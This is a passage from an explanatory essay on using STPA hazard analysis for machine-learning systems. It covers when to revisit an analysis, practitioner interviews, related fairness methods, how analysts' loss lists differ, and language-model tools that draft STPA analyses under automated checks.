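A control structure can also change while the software stays the same. Rismani and colleagues drew two diagrams of the sepsis tool in use. Physicians are at the top of the diagram in which they may ignore the tool, but they are below the tool in the one where the hospital requires them to use it, because it then constrains what they do. A manager could make the tool mandatory with one email, and the developers might never hear of it.

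| Event | What to reopen first | Question to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Intended system | Have the patients, labels or warning threshold changed? |
| A new use | Purpose and stakeholders | Who does the output affect now that it did not affect before? |
| A new deployer | Places, assumptions and boundary | Which assumptions are false here, and what can this deployer control? |
| A rule that staff must use the tool | Intended system and boundary | Can anyone still overrule it, and at what cost? |
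| A warning sign for an assumption | Everything that relied on the assumption | Which constraints no longer hold? |
| An incident or near miss | Losses and hazards | Was this harm on the list? |

After an incident, the analysts can work out which part of the analysis to repair:

1. If the harm is not on the list of losses, they probably missed a stakeholder or something that stakeholder values.
2. If the loss is on the list but no hazard describes the state that led to it, they need a new hazard or a wider boundary.
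3. If both are there, the first step did its job, and the fault lies in a later step or in how the organisation enforced the constraint.

Teams should also set a fixed review date, perhaps once a year, because a slow loss such as deskilling may never produce an incident.

### What 30 practitioners thought of it

*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* reports interviews with 30 practitioners at six companies, held between June and August 2022. The participants were 11 researchers, nine analysts or advisers, eight managers and two engineers, all with experience of assessing ML systems for social and ethical risks. Most interviews lasted about an hour. The interviewer spent roughly five minutes explaining STPA, using a new surgical technique as the example, and then ten minutes discussing it. FMEA got the same amount of time, and the interviewer alternated which method came first.

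Participants liked starting from stakeholders and losses, but some wanted normative guidance, partly because their companies' published AI principles did not specify which stakeholders to put first. When they discussed FMEA, participants also asked how far they should protect the company's interests rather than those of users or society. A product manager pointed out that the people with the right expertise are usually not on the team, so finding them and explaining the project takes time.

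Participants also worried about where to draw the system's boundary. They suggested drawing it around either the company's internal processes or people's interactions with the product, and some questioned how anyone could draw a control structure for ecological harm. One researcher said it was hard "to get people to write down a model of the entire system", but a manager thought a control structure would help by limiting where the team had to look.

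The control criterion resolves part of the ecological question. A developer can choose where to train a model and how much computing to use, so "Training draws cooling water from a region that is short of it" could be a hazard inside the developer's boundary, even though the developer cannot control a drought. The combined demand of many developers would need a higher-level analysis, probably by a water authority.

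The study is good evidence of what practitioners find appealing or worrying about STPA, but it can't show how well they would do the first step, because nobody carried out a full analysis. No participant had expertise in safety engineering, and most worked for large multinational companies and lived in North America. The researchers recruited them through their own networks and referrals. People who already work on ethical risks may also be more sympathetic to STPA than the product teams who would have to change their designs. Even so, participants wanted concrete evidence of what STPA delivers before they would explore it.

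### What later work has added

PHASE meets some of these requests with categories of loss, templates and worked examples. Rismani and colleagues improved its wording using feedback from four graduate students who tested an early draft. They say the pilot helped to validate the guideline, but they report no figures on which losses the students found or missed. Four readers are enough to show that an instruction is confusing, but too few to show that people who follow the guideline will produce good lists.

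The text-to-image case gives a rough idea of how long the analysis takes. The lead author spent 10 to 12 hours on each of its three boundaries, or 30 to 36 hours in all. This covers all four steps of STPA but apparently not the eight interviews and the workshop that supplied the material. A team new to the method would need longer. In the insulin case, three analysts met every two weeks from February to August 2023.

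*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends that AI companies without a structured method start with a small trial, in which one or two people analyse the hazards of a single threat model (one way an AI system might lead to serious harm). Someone who already works in system safety could learn enough in a few weeks, and later analyses could reuse parts of the first. A company could then find out with little effort whether STPA suits it. But a company that starts with a threat model has already decided which harm matters, so the trial would reveal little about how well its staff can choose losses.

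*Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* (Broccia, Lelii and colleagues, 2026) tests a related method on real recruitment work. The method adapts Preliminary Hazard Analysis, an older technique for listing hazards early and rating their severity and likelihood. Analysts map a process, look for possible unfairness at each step, actor and decision, rate what they find, and propose changes.

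The researchers first presented a fictional AI-assisted recruitment process to experts in two focus groups. The experts saw benefits in the method's structure, but their discussions suggested that it needed more back-and-forth with people who know the field. The researchers then applied the method to recruitment at a company that makes industrial machinery and at a public higher-education institution. They reconstructed each process from interviews, and staff checked the reconstructions.

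Fairness hazards were found in up to 27 percent of the elements of a process. The proposed changes included independent review and collective decisions. The practitioners involved confirmed that the hazards were relevant and that most of the changes were appropriate, but warned that local circumstances might hinder them.

The 27 percent measures how widespread the hazards were on the map, not the share of all fairness problems that the method found, which is unknown. Staff confirmed the hazards they were shown, but a rejected applicant might have noticed different ones. The researchers had also chosen unfairness as the harm before they began, so their results are better evidence about finding hazards for a known loss than about deciding which losses to list.

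The method lets analysts rate the impact of a difference in treatment as "none" if the difference is intentional and justified and raises no fairness concern. The difference stays on record, so somebody can challenge it later. This feature would be useful in STPA as well.

### Why analysts reach different lists

Rismani and colleagues accept that the analysts' own values and assumptions affect the result. Suppose two people read the same file on the sepsis tool. One leaves needless blood tests off the list of losses because she thinks they are acceptable if treatment comes earlier, while the other includes them because he has watched a baby go through them. The level of detail may also differ, with one analyst writing "harm to the baby" where the other lists late treatment, needless antibiotics and needless tests. The analysts' training also matters. A product manager in the 2022 interviews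 said that sociologists tend to start from harm and engineers from failure. If the two analysts draw different system boundaries, they will find different hazards even when they agree on every loss.

Some of these differences are only in the wording. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, ran into this problem when they compared STPA results from different language models. Their software originally matched entries by their identifiers, so it reported total disagreement when two models used different names for the same controller. They replaced this with a measure of shared words. If *A* and *B* are the sets of words in two entries, leaving out common words such as "of", the similarity is:

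*J* = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

The software can treat two entries as a match if *J* is above 0.4. For example, "strangers learn private details of a baby's health" and "outsiders see private details of a baby's health record" share four words out of nine, so *J* is 0.44 and they match. "A baby dies" and "death of an infant" share none, so *J* is 0. When the researchers used a second language model to compare entries by meaning instead, match rates for losses, hazards, unsafe control actions and constraints were 43 to 61 percentage points higher. People comparing lists by hand should likewise merge entries that mean the same thing before deciding how much the lists differ.

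PHASE suggests using several analysts, chosen for their different backgrounds, and checking their lists against one another. Rismani and colleagues do not report a test of this advice, but a method that ecologists use to estimate animal populations shows when it is likely to help. If one analyst finds *n*₁ losses, another finds *n*₂, and *m* are on both lists, the estimated total is:

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

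Suppose the first analyst finds eight losses and the second finds six, with four in common. Together they have found ten, and the estimated total is 8 × 6 / 4 = 12, so they have probably missed about two. If all six of the second analyst's losses were also on the first analyst's list, the estimate would be eight, and that list would appear complete.

The formula assumes that the analysts work independently and that every loss is equally easy to find, which is rarely true. Two engineers from the same office may both forget the parents, and their close agreement would then be misleading. A second analyst is therefore most useful when they are likely to notice different things from the first, as the outside groups did with De Troya and colleagues' maps of Avola.

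If only one person noticed a loss, the team should ask the stakeholder concerned whether that loss would be acceptable. The team should not settle differences by majority vote, because a vote would remove these losses.

### Language models as assistants

Tetteh and colleagues also built a tool in which a language model drafts a whole STPA, and applied STPA to the tool. The hazards they found include the model citing a safety standard that does not exist and a report going out with unresolved errors. They derived rules for the tool from these hazards and wrote software checks to enforce them.

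The tool checks the later steps much more strictly than the first. The model writes the losses, hazards and control structure freely. The software then creates four slots for each control action of each controller, one for each type of unsafe control action, and the model must fill each slot or explain why it doesn't apply. If the model lists five controllers with three actions each, there are 5 × 3 × 4 = 60 slots. If it leaves out the parents, who can refuse a test or ask for a second opinion, the software never creates the eight slots for those two actions, and the tool can still report that all 60 are full.

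The tool then runs eight automatic checks for faults such as vague language, overconfidence, unverified standards and broken links between entries. It won't produce a PDF or send an email until the errors are fixed, unless an engineer writes down a reason for overriding it. Human teams could copy this rule. But none of the checks compares the losses with anything a stakeholder has said.

The 21 rules about the content of the analysis raised the tool's average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85 on 20 adversarial test cases that the researchers had not used to write the rules. A general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest did not produce a similar improvement. How many of the rules the tool recovered when it analysed its own design depended on the model. A pair of Claude models recovered 18 of those 21 rules and all eight of the rules about record-keeping and oversight, while a weaker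 pair recovered 12 and three. Newer models will probably do better still at anything an analyst can work out from a design document.

With fixed settings, the tool gave stable results with models from five vendors, producing between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. Stable results make the work easier to audit, but a tool can still leave out the same stakeholder every time. A larger number also does not mean a better analysis, as the trail app's 145 losses showed.

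It helps to measure separately how many entries on a list are real losses and how many of the real losses are on the list. The numbers below are invented, for a case in which stakeholders would find ten losses unacceptable.

| List | Entries | Real losses included | Share of entries that are real | Share of real losses found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short list by one analyst | 6 | 5 | 83% | 50% |
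| Long list by a language model | 100 | 9 | 9% | 90% |

The long list is a better starting point if someone has time to review it with stakeholders. Otherwise the short list would be safer, because the nine real losses in the long list may get no more attention than the other 91 entries.

A team can estimate the last column for its own project by asking a model for a list of losses before interviewing anyone, putting the list away, and later counting how many of the losses that people named were on it. This would take almost no effort, and the team would learn how far to trust the model on the next project of the same kind. If the model listed only six of ten losses that people named, the other four would show what kinds of loss it tends to miss.

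### Whether a broader first step prevents more harm

None of these studies tests whether a broad first step leads to less harm than a narrow one. Researchers have mostly compared what different methods find, as Rismani and colleagues did with FMEA and STPA. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) surveys 31 papers on using STPA for systems with ML components and describes the effectiveness of the earlier extensions as unclear. It then introduces its own extension and compares it with ordinary STPA on an automatic emergency braking system. A method that finds more hazards gives engineers more chances to prevent harm, but the extra hazards may be trivial, or engineers may not act on them.

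A direct test of whether a broader first step reduces losses would have to be very large. If one deployment in 100 ended in a serious loss and a broader first step halved that rate, researchers would need about 4,700 systems in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. They would also have to assign teams to each approach at random, because an organisation that chooses to consult widely is probably more careful in other ways.

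A smaller experiment could use projects that have already gone wrong. Researchers would give teams only the documents that existed before the failure, assign each team at random to a narrow or a broad first step, and count how many teams listed the loss that later occurred. The researchers would need obscure cases, since many participants would recognise COMPAS or the hospital software that predicted costs. They would also need some projects that went well, to see how many false alarms the broader approach adds. A few dozen teams might be enough to detect a large difference in what they list, but the experiment would not show whether managers act on the list.
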